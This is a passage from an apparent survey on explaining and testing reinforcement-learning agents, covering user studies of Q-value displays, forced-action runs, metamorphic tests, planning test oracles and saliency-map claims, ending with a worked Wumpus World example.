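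Trust in a bad agent is a failure of the explanation, so a higher average is not always an improvement. Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, worked with agents for Amidar, the game in which small changes to the board had made a DQN play much worse. Their display plots two quantities during play. One is the distance to the nearest training state, measured inside the network, and the other is the value estimate error:

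VEE = Σ_t | Q̂(s_t, a_t) − G_t |

Here G_t is the discounted return the agent collects from step t onward, and the sum runs from the present to the end of the game. The display also includes a written description of the graph and indicates whether the agent would still earn at least 75% of its usual reward after certain changes to the board.

This display is more useful than Q-values alone because it compares them with what happened. The program has to play out the rest of the game first, so it can't show the error live. The error also shrinks as the game goes on because it is summed over the remaining steps. If every estimate is wrong by 0.5, VEE is 50 with 100 steps left and 5 with 10 left. An agent can also have a low error and play badly, as did the agents that earned nothing in Montezuma's Revenge.

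The user study had only 18 participants, some of whom saw the full display while the others saw just the game. With the display, average trust was 3.32 out of 5 and average acceptance was 4.02. Without it, they were 2.60 and 2.67. Druce and colleagues claim significant increases in both, but the trust result has a p-value of 0.058, which appears to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.12. The acceptance questions asked whether the interface helped people understand how the agent would perform, so it isn't surprising that an interface with explanations scored higher. All the statements were positive, which raises scores from people who tend to agree, and the group with the display had about 15 minutes of training, while the other group had less than five.

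Even a clear rise in average trust would have been ambiguous, because participants watched three agents with different training, and a good display should raise trust in the reliable ones and lower it in the brittle ones. In a separate test, participants predicted how well each agent would do in 36 game situations, a task close to judging the agents. Participants who saw the display were only slightly more accurate, and the researchers called the result inconclusive.

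In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) found a larger benefit from an explanation that doesn't use Q-values. Their 70 participants watched an agent fail to make coffee in four scenes and had to identify what had changed in its surroundings. Everyone saw a video and snapshots of the failure, and 37 people also saw generated images of how the scene would have had to look for the agent to act correctly. Those 37 identified the change 65% of the time, compared with 27% for the other 33 people and about 6% for guessing.

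People who saw the images also reported more satisfaction and more trust, even though the researchers had deliberately overfitted the agents to make them fail and participants had seen them fail all four times. Participants may have been rating the report on the failure rather than the agent, as one of the trust questions refers to "the tool".

### Telling good agents from bad ones

Only eight participants in the strategy-game study pointed out that the agent's Q-values predicted large penalties for damaging its own side even when it was about to attack an enemy. All eight were among the roughly 60 who had seen reward bars. This is some evidence that Q-values can reveal problems that are invisible in the agent's play, although most people missed this one.

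Anderson and colleagues call these values a possible "bug" and attribute them to SARSA, which learned the value of a policy that sometimes attacked friends at random. As on the cliff grid, the estimates could have been accurate for the exploring agent but too low for the greedy one. The trained agent generally played well, so a person who took its "paranoia" as a sign of bad play would have been wrong.

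The most direct test of judgement is in Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, with 270 participants. An agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles while an attacker sometimes interfered with its actions. The researchers protected it with one of three safety methods, called AdvExRL, RRL-MF and SQRL. One Q-value estimated the agent's future reward and another its future cost from safety violations. Participants saw these Q-values for the riskiest moments, a graph summarising the agent's whole strategy, or a graph with the Q-values added. They then chose the safer of two agents, one protected and one not. With 30 people in each group, the percentages in the paper correspond to these numbers of correct choices:

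| Explanation | AdvExRL | RRL-MF | SQRL | Total out of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-values only | 12 | 28 | 23 | 63 |
| Graph only | 25 | 27 | 24 | 76 |
| Graph with Q-values | 21 | 27 | 25 | 73 |

Adding Q-values to the graph didn't help people choose the safer agent. People who saw only Q-values did worse than those who saw the graph, but the whole difference came from AdvExRL, where the Q-value group made 12 correct choices out of 30, about what we might expect from guessing. With the other two methods, both groups made 51 correct choices out of 60. AdvExRL also protected the agent best in the researchers' own tests, so people who saw only Q-values did worst where the safety difference should have been easiest to see.

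The study had no group without an explanation, so we can't tell whether Q-values alone were better than nothing. Participants had also watched videos of the unprotected agent failing and the protected one succeeding. Shefin and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the final outcome directly influenced the choices of people who were shown graphs. To test whether an explanation improves judgement, researchers would need to have people choose before they know which agent succeeds.

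The study's other questions asked what the agent would do at a risky moment, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely. For unprotected agents, people answered 48% of questions correctly with Q-values alone and 60% with either graph. For protected agents, they answered 69% correctly with Q-values alone, 74% with the graph alone and 77% with both. These averages combine questions about prediction and judgement, so the small gain from adding Q-values to the graph could have come from either.

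Another way to measure judgement is to ask people whether they would let the agent act for them. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) did this after participants had given an agent feedback and seen how its behaviour changed. Satisfaction was similar for all the explanations, but people delegated most often when they saw examples chosen to make the change obvious. The final agents also scored highest in that group, and it was the only group in which agents' scores differed significantly between people who delegated and people who didn't. This measure can distinguish justified trust from trust in general.

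### Convincing displays of wrong values

None of these studies deliberately showed people wrong Q-values to see whether their trust increased, though it plausibly could. In the second warehouse, where the van is often missing and the drive is worth only 5.4, the warehouse robot would still display 9 for the drive and 6 for the near box. A user would see that large gap and probably approve of the drive. A robot with correct values would choose the box, but its values of 6 and 5.4 would look less decisive, so someone who takes a large gap as a sign of competence would trust the robot with the wrong values.

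Overestimation would make this worse, since an agent whose Q-values are too high looks successful on the display. In the altered games of Amidar, the agent's values were always too high, even when it mostly stood still. Its bars could therefore have looked reassuring when a person should have taken over.

Most people also can't recognize an impossible Q-value. In the experiment by Alabdulkarim and colleagues, reaching the goal earned less than 1 and no other event earned anything positive, but the displayed averages were above 9. The values may have been rescaled, which wouldn't affect their order. Participants had been told only that higher was better, so they couldn't have distinguished rescaling from a large error.

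Researchers could test directly whether Q-values help people judge an agent by using a small environment such as Taxi, where the optimal values can be calculated. Some participants would only watch the agents play, while others would also see their Q-values, which would be accurate for some agents and inflated for others. All participants would then say which agents they would use and which actions were mistakes. With one answer per person, about 120 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting an increase in correct answers from 70% to 85%. The researchers would need to report the results for inflated values separately, because Q-values that help people recognise good agents could also make them accept more bad ones.

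## Checking a learned strategy by its behaviour

An inspector can also test an agent's choices directly, without relying on anyone's impression of its Q-values. The inspector uses the Q-values to make predictions, then checks those predictions against the agent's actions and returns.

### Forcing each action in turn

The simplest way to check a ranking of actions is to try them all. The inspector sets a simulator to the state in question, makes the agent take one action, lets its policy choose every later action, and records the discounted return. After many runs for each action, the inspector compares the average returns.

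The number of runs depends on how much the returns vary and how small a difference matters. Suppose the returns have a standard deviation of 1 and the true difference between two actions is 0.1. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, the inspector needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 / 0.1)² ≈ 1,570

runs per action. A difference of 1 would take only about 16. Testing all 18 actions of an Atari agent to the finer standard would take more than 28,000 runs for a single state, so it makes sense to test only the few actions whose order is in doubt.

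Using the same random seeds for both actions can reduce the number of runs needed. A seed determines the random numbers that a simulator draws, so two runs with the same seed can have the same luck. If the inspector tries both actions with each seed and averages the differences in return, the shared luck cancels out. When the paired returns have a correlation of ρ, the number of runs per action falls to 1,570 × (1 − ρ), which is 157 for ρ = 0.9. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a test case as a starting state plus a key that fixes all the randomness in the simulator, which suits this method. The inspector still needs more than one seed, because a decision that leads to failure with one seed may be beneficial with others (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, 2022).

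The saving disappears if luck affects only one of the actions. In the second warehouse, driving to the bay returns 9 when the van is there and 1.8 when it isn't, while the near box always returns 6. Driving to the bay averages 5.4, and the inspector would need about 280 forced drives for the same chance of showing that this is worse than going to the box.

These runs estimate Q^π, not Q*, because the agent's own policy makes every later choice. If a forced action earns more on average than the agent's usual one, the usual one is not optimal, since a policy that changed only that choice would do better. But an action that earns less may still be the best one if the agent chooses badly afterwards. For example, the drive would earn less than the near box if the robot still left half its parcels on the floor. To test the drive fairly, the inspector would have to correct the robot's choice at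 the bay as well.

If there are many actions, the highest average is probably inflated by chance, so the inspector should confirm the result with fresh runs. The method also requires a simulator that can start from any state, and the results apply only to the environment it simulates.

### Comparing the agent with a reference

A reference policy can supply the better continuation that forced-action runs lack. For a small problem, the reference policy can be the exact solution, as in the check of Noel's Blotto agent. For a larger one, it might be a planning program or a set of hand-written rules.

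Lee (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents by Policy Comparison*, finds the states worth examining by switching from the agent's policy to a baseline policy at each candidate state and calculating how much the later reward changes. The states with the largest change count as the most important. Unlike the spread between an agent's Q-values, this measure doesn't depend on the agent's estimates for actions it has rarely tried. However, the baseline policy chooses every action after the switch, so a higher reward doesn't show which of the agent's own later actions would have lowered the reward.

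Other researchers compare the agent's rules with those of the reference. *Interpreting Deep Q-Networks* (Pawlicki, Dobies and colleagues, 2024) does this in Wumpus World, a four-by-four cave with a bar of gold, three pits and a monster called the Wumpus. The agent has to bring the gold back to the entrance. It perceives a breeze next to a pit, a stench next to the Wumpus, a glitter on the gold's square and a bump when it walks into a wall. The reference is a logic-based agent that remembers what it has perceived and works out which squares are safe.

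The researchers trained three DQN agents: a baseline, an "explorative" one with different rewards, and one with those rewards and a memory of past breezes, stenches and walls. They recorded what each agent perceived and did, then trained a decision tree to predict its actions. Each path through the tree gives a rule, such as "if there is a glitter and no stench, grab the gold". Two rules match if they share at least 60% of their combined conditions. All four agents played the same 10,000 games:

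| Agent | Games won | Games survived | Rules | Matches with logic agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline DQN | 31.5% | 71.7% | 12 | 4 |
| Explorative DQN | 38.0% | 79.0% | 12 | 5 |
| DQN with memory | 45.2% | 85.2% | 13 | 7 |
| Logic agent | 50.8% | 100% | 9 | – |

In this table, the agents with more matching rules also play better, but the paper's results for larger caves don't fit that pattern. As the cave grew from four by four to seven by seven, the memory agent's matches rose from 7 of its 15 rules to 16 of 17, but its win rate fell from 44% to 15%. Similar rules are therefore poor evidence of good play. The matching formula also compares only the rules' conditions, so two rules could match but have different actions.

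The rules also reproduce the policies imperfectly. Each tree predicted only about 70% of its agent's actions correctly, and Pawlicki and colleagues warn that some extracted rules may never operate in the original agent. The researchers wrote the logic agent's rules themselves, so its extracted rules can be checked against the originals. One original rule is to shoot when the Wumpus is certainly ahead, but the extracted list contains no rule for shooting. A rule's absence from a DQN's list is therefore weak evidence that the DQN doesn't follow it.

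On Atari games, the rules can also be hard to interpret. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) fitted decision trees to several agents, including a DQN, using states near the boundary between two actions. A typical condition is whether "feature 12" of the network's summary of the screen is below 14,173. A person can use such a rule to find the right action without learning anything about the agent's strategy.

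A reference can also be a poor standard. The logic agent never died, but in about half its games it ran out of squares it knew to be safe and walked back and forth until time ran out. An agent that took a sensible risk at that point would break the reference's rules but might earn more.

### Relations that must hold

When there is no reference, an inspector can use metamorphic testing, a software engineering technique for programs whose correct output is unknown. The inspector specifies how the output should change when the input changes. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) gives the example of a program that computes factorials. If its answer for n is r, its answer for n + 1 should be r × (n + 1), and we can check this without knowing either factorial.

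Symmetry is the most familiar relation of this kind, and checking it alone revealed errors in the Blotto agent's Q-values. Comparing values or returns is safer than comparing actions, because an optimal agent can break a tie differently in two mirrored states. *Gimitest* (2026) notes that such relations are necessary for correctness but not sufficient, so an agent that passes the test may still be wrong.

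Eniser and colleagues use a relation that applies to many more tasks, which is that making a situation easier shouldn't make the result worse. In one of their three test games, a car has to get through traffic on a two-lane highway. Removing some of the other cars can't make a crash harder to avoid, because the driver could make the same moves as before. Write P_π for the probability that policy π crashes and P* for the lowest probability any policy can achieve. If π crashes more often in the easier situation, then

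P*(easy) ≤ P*(hard) ≤ P_π(hard) < P_π(easy)

so the agent crashes more often in the easy situation than it has to. The inspector doesn't need to know P* or the right move.

The program π-fuzz collects a varied set of states by random walks and makes up to 500 small changes to each. The changes have to be small because an agent that does well in a hard state rarely fails in a much easier one. The program found thousands of distinct faults, even in well-trained policies. Most were found by comparing single runs with the same seed, which is fast but can produce false alarms. Running both states repeatedly is more reliable but takes much longer. Blüml and colleagues apply the same relation on a larger scale with their simplified Atari games.

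If an agent can encounter an easier state in deployment, failing in that state is an error when the agent is judged by its performance in deployment. Its policy may still have been optimal for training if that state never occurred during training.

Metamorphic tests are also spreading to newer systems. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision Language Action Enabled Robots* (2026) applies them to robots that turn a written instruction and camera images into motor commands. A conventional test of these robots would need a separate definition of success for every instruction.

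### Test oracles in planning

Researchers in AI planning have developed these ideas furthest. In their problems, every action has a known cost and result, and the agent has to reach a goal at the lowest total cost. They call a state a bug if the policy fails to reach the goal from there when some plan would, or reaches it at a higher cost than necessary. In either case, the policy's return from that state is lower than the optimal return. In *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023) note that deciding whether a state is a bug is as hard as planning optimally, so they use test oracles, procedures that can prove some states to be bugs and leave the rest undecided.

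The shortest plan from a state can be no longer than any plan known to reach the goal from there. If the policy needs 15 steps from some state and another method reaches the goal in 12, the policy has a bug at that state, even if the best plan takes only 8. Eisenhut and colleagues use the limit for one state to derive limits for related states. Their oracles found bugs much faster than searching for a better plan from each state, and combining the two methods was almost always best.

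*Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann, 2026) takes its alternative plans from copies of the network saved earlier in training. An earlier copy may be worse overall but better from a certain point on. The oracle can then join the tested policy's plan up to that point with the copy's plan after it, which can give a better plan than either alone.

They tested this in ten planning domains, with 20 saved copies to choose from. For four of the domains, the table shows the percentage of test states that each method proved to be bugs. "Earlier oracles" means relations between states combined with search.

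| Domain | Policy's result | Earlier oracles | Saved copies | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | failed | 48.1 | 35.4 | 75.0 |
| Blocksworld | reached goal | 33.4 | 68.5 | 77.4 |
| Floortile | failed | 2.6 | 9.3 | 9.6 |
| Floortile | reached goal | 31.6 | 23.3 | 32.4 |
| Sokoban | failed | 73.2 | 6.1 | 73.2 |
| Sokoban | reached goal | 28.5 | 5.3 | 28.5 |
| Transport | failed | 98.6 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
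| Transport | reached goal | 36.9 | 47.1 | 56.3 |

Each flagged state comes with a proof, so these figures are minimum rates of suboptimal behaviour. In Blocksworld, a better plan existed for at least 77% of the states from which the policy reached the goal, which a success rate alone would not have shown. The low figures are harder to interpret. In Floortile, about 90% of the failures remain undecided, and they could be states with no solution or bugs that the oracles missed.

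These policies choose actions without Q-values, but the test needs only actions and their costs, so it would work just as well for a DQN. Earlier copies of the agent are usually saved during training. In Racetrack, the test would automatically have flagged the positions where Groß and colleagues found an earlier copy better than the final one. If chance affects the results, the inspector would have to compare average returns instead of single runs.

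### Changing the scene

The tests so far show whether an agent's choice is good, but researchers also make claims about why the agent made it, many of them based on saliency maps. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers. Forty of them proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three of the 46 had any further experimental support.

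Their method starts by rewriting a claim in three parts: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned to recognise something, which results in a particular behaviour. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, people often claim that agents learn to aim at tunnels through the wall of bricks. Rewritten this way, the claim is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel, which results in moving the paddle to send the ball there.

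The next step is to change the game in a way that lets us predict the agent's behaviour from the claim. Atrey and colleagues used versions of the Atari games that let them edit the position of every object. Editing the game is better than blurring or masking pixels, because the agent still sees a picture that the game could produce. The change should also leave the relevant concept intact. A tunnel moved sideways is still a tunnel, but moving the player may alter several things at once.

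They tested three claims on agents with an actor and a critic:

- When they moved the tunnel in Breakout, its saliency changed with its position. It was weaker when the bricks moved left and stronger when they moved right, and moving the ball and paddle too did not restore the original pattern.
- In Amidar, the score display was often as salient as the player, which suggested that the agent used it as a guide. They fixed the displayed score, made it count down from 3,000, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. Each change affected how much reward the agent collected, often because it died early, but the display remained about as salient as before.
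- Enemies in Amidar seemed more salient when they were close. Moving the enemies nearer or further away produced no significant change in their saliency.

The Amidar score result is the most informative, because it shows that the agent's play depended on a number that has no effect on the game. The saliency map highlighted the score display but did not show which changes to it would harm the agent's play. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses but not for confirming them.

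The other two results are less conclusive than they look. In Breakout, the researchers measured where the saliency was, not where the agent sent the ball, so the agent could still have been aiming at the tunnel. In the enemy test, they report no correlation between distance and saliency during normal play, but their table lists a correlation of −0.275 for the fourth enemy, with a very small p-value. When they moved that enemy, the slope was −0.011, slightly steeper than the −0.008 in normal play, but with a p-value of 0.75. The experiment was too noisy to rule out an effect as large as the one in normal play.

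The same method works for claims based on Q-values. It is best to measure behaviour directly, as Langosco and colleagues did when they let the agent pass through the end wall in CoinRun.

### Checklists for agents that plan

Some agents choose an action by searching through possible futures, so an inspector can check their predictions as well as their values. *Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022) adapts CheckList, a method for testing language software, to such an agent. The agent plays Tug-of-War, a strategy game in which two players buy buildings that produce soldiers to attack each other's bases. Before each purchase, the agent looks two steps ahead. One learned model predicts the next state, another ranks the possible actions, and a third estimates the chance of winning.

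The inspector writes rules describing what the agent's predictions should never contain, and a database search finds every violation. There are three types of rule:

- Static rules concern one predicted state. An agent that has already lost shouldn't have a chance of winning above zero.
- Transition rules compare a state with the one predicted to follow it. A base can't regain health, for example.
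- Symmetry rules compare predictions for two versions of a state, such as one with the upper and lower lanes of the map swapped.

The agent's developers tried the method on one game that the agent had lost, although it normally won 80% to 90% of its games. In 26,540 of the 103,520 predicted transitions, the health of the enemy's upper base rose by more than 5 points, which the rules of the game make impossible. In another 6,311, the enemy's base lost health although the agent had no buildings to produce attackers. The agent's win rate would not have revealed either error.

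These errors don't explain the defeat. The developers looked at only one lost game, so the errors may be just as common in games the agent won. Many of them may also be in branches of the search that had no influence on the agent's choice. The developers could check this by correcting the impossible predictions, repeating the search and seeing whether the agent picks a different action. If it does, forced-action runs could show whether that action is better.

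In a separate study, seven graduate students who had taken a reinforcement-learning course used the tool for up to 90 minutes after a 30-minute tutorial. They wrote 126 rules. The researchers judged that 98 followed from the rules of the game and 12 described things that are usually true. About two-thirds of these 110 valid rules were original rather than adapted from examples. The most common kind (26 rules) covered cases where the agent predicted a win or loss that couldn't happen.

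The method therefore takes little of people's time, but it works only if the agent plans with states that people can understand. Lam and colleagues exclude agents such as MuZero, which searches through states represented in its own internal code. People can also apply static and symmetry rules, such as a limit on the highest possible return, to an ordinary table of Q-values.

### Surprising moves

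The remaining 16 of the students' 126 rules were wrong because they rested on false assumptions about the game. This directly supports the main objection to behavioural tests, that "expected behaviour" means what the tester expects. A tester who misunderstands the task will report faults that aren't there, and a good but surprising move will look like a mistake. For example, a tester who believed in sacrificing a field would have written rules for a Blotto agent that rejected the best strategy against a random opponent.

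Some tests depend on such beliefs much less than others. Assuming that less traffic is easier to avoid is safer than assuming that a driver should brake. Forced-action runs need no assumption about which move is right. A tester who thinks the agent should have done something else can force that action and compare the returns. A higher return for the tester's action proves that the agent's choice was not optimal.

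A lower return doesn't prove the tester wrong, because the agent may not know how to follow up an unfamiliar move. In that case, a planner or other strong player should play on from each of the two moves, much as Stockfish independently evaluated chess gambits. If the agent's move still does better, the tester should revise the rule.

I think this reply works for judging whether a strategy is optimal in training and, if the simulator is accurate, in deployment. It doesn't work for judging whether the strategy matches the designer's intention, because returns measure only the reward as written. The robot that drives a fragile parcel to the van would have the highest return in any comparison. The standard for matching the designer's intention is what the designer expects, which the designer has to state before seeing what the agent does.

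### From a Q-value to a test

The baseline DQN in Wumpus World is a good example of a strategy to test. After bumping into a wall, it turned in only 83 of 2,030 cases and otherwise tried to walk forward again. Pawlicki and colleagues suggest that it preferred the small penalty for a bump to the risk of turning and then falling into a pit. Suppose that its Q-values after a bump are −50 for moving forward and −300 for turning. An inspector could proceed as follows:

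1. Turn the reading into a claim that could be false, and find a rival explanation. The claim here is that the agent avoids turning because its next moves would probably kill it. A rival is that it met too few bumps in training to learn the value of turning.
2. Do the checks that need no new runs. If the Q-values are outside the possible range, or their order keeps changing between late copies of the network, there is no stable reading to explain.
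3. Write down what each explanation predicts. If the claim is right and the Q-values are accurate, forced turns should lead to more deaths than forced bumps and return about 250 less. If the rival is right, turning may do no worse.
4. Decide in advance how many games to use, save them at the moment of a bump, and force both actions in each one. If turning earns more, moving forward is a mistake.
5. If turning earns less, try a better continuation. An agent that keeps turning on the spot is as safe as one that keeps walking into the wall, and it pays 1 per step instead of at least 5. With the discount factor of 0.9 used in training, the totals are about 10 and at least 50. Walking into the wall would then not be optimal, even if the agent's forecast of its own behaviour after a turn is accurate.
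6. Compare the best behaviour found with what the designer wanted. Turning on the spot doesn't bring back any gold. The agent loses 1,000 points if it runs out of time, but at this discount factor a penalty 90 steps away counts for less than 0.1, so the fault is partly in the training problem.

Pawlicki and colleagues raised their explorative agent's penalty for hitting a wall from 5 to 50 and cut its penalty for dying from 1,000 to 100. Afterwards, wall hits no longer appeared in the agent's extracted rules, and it won more games. This fits their explanation, but they changed several other rewards at the same time, so only testing each change separately could show which one made the difference.
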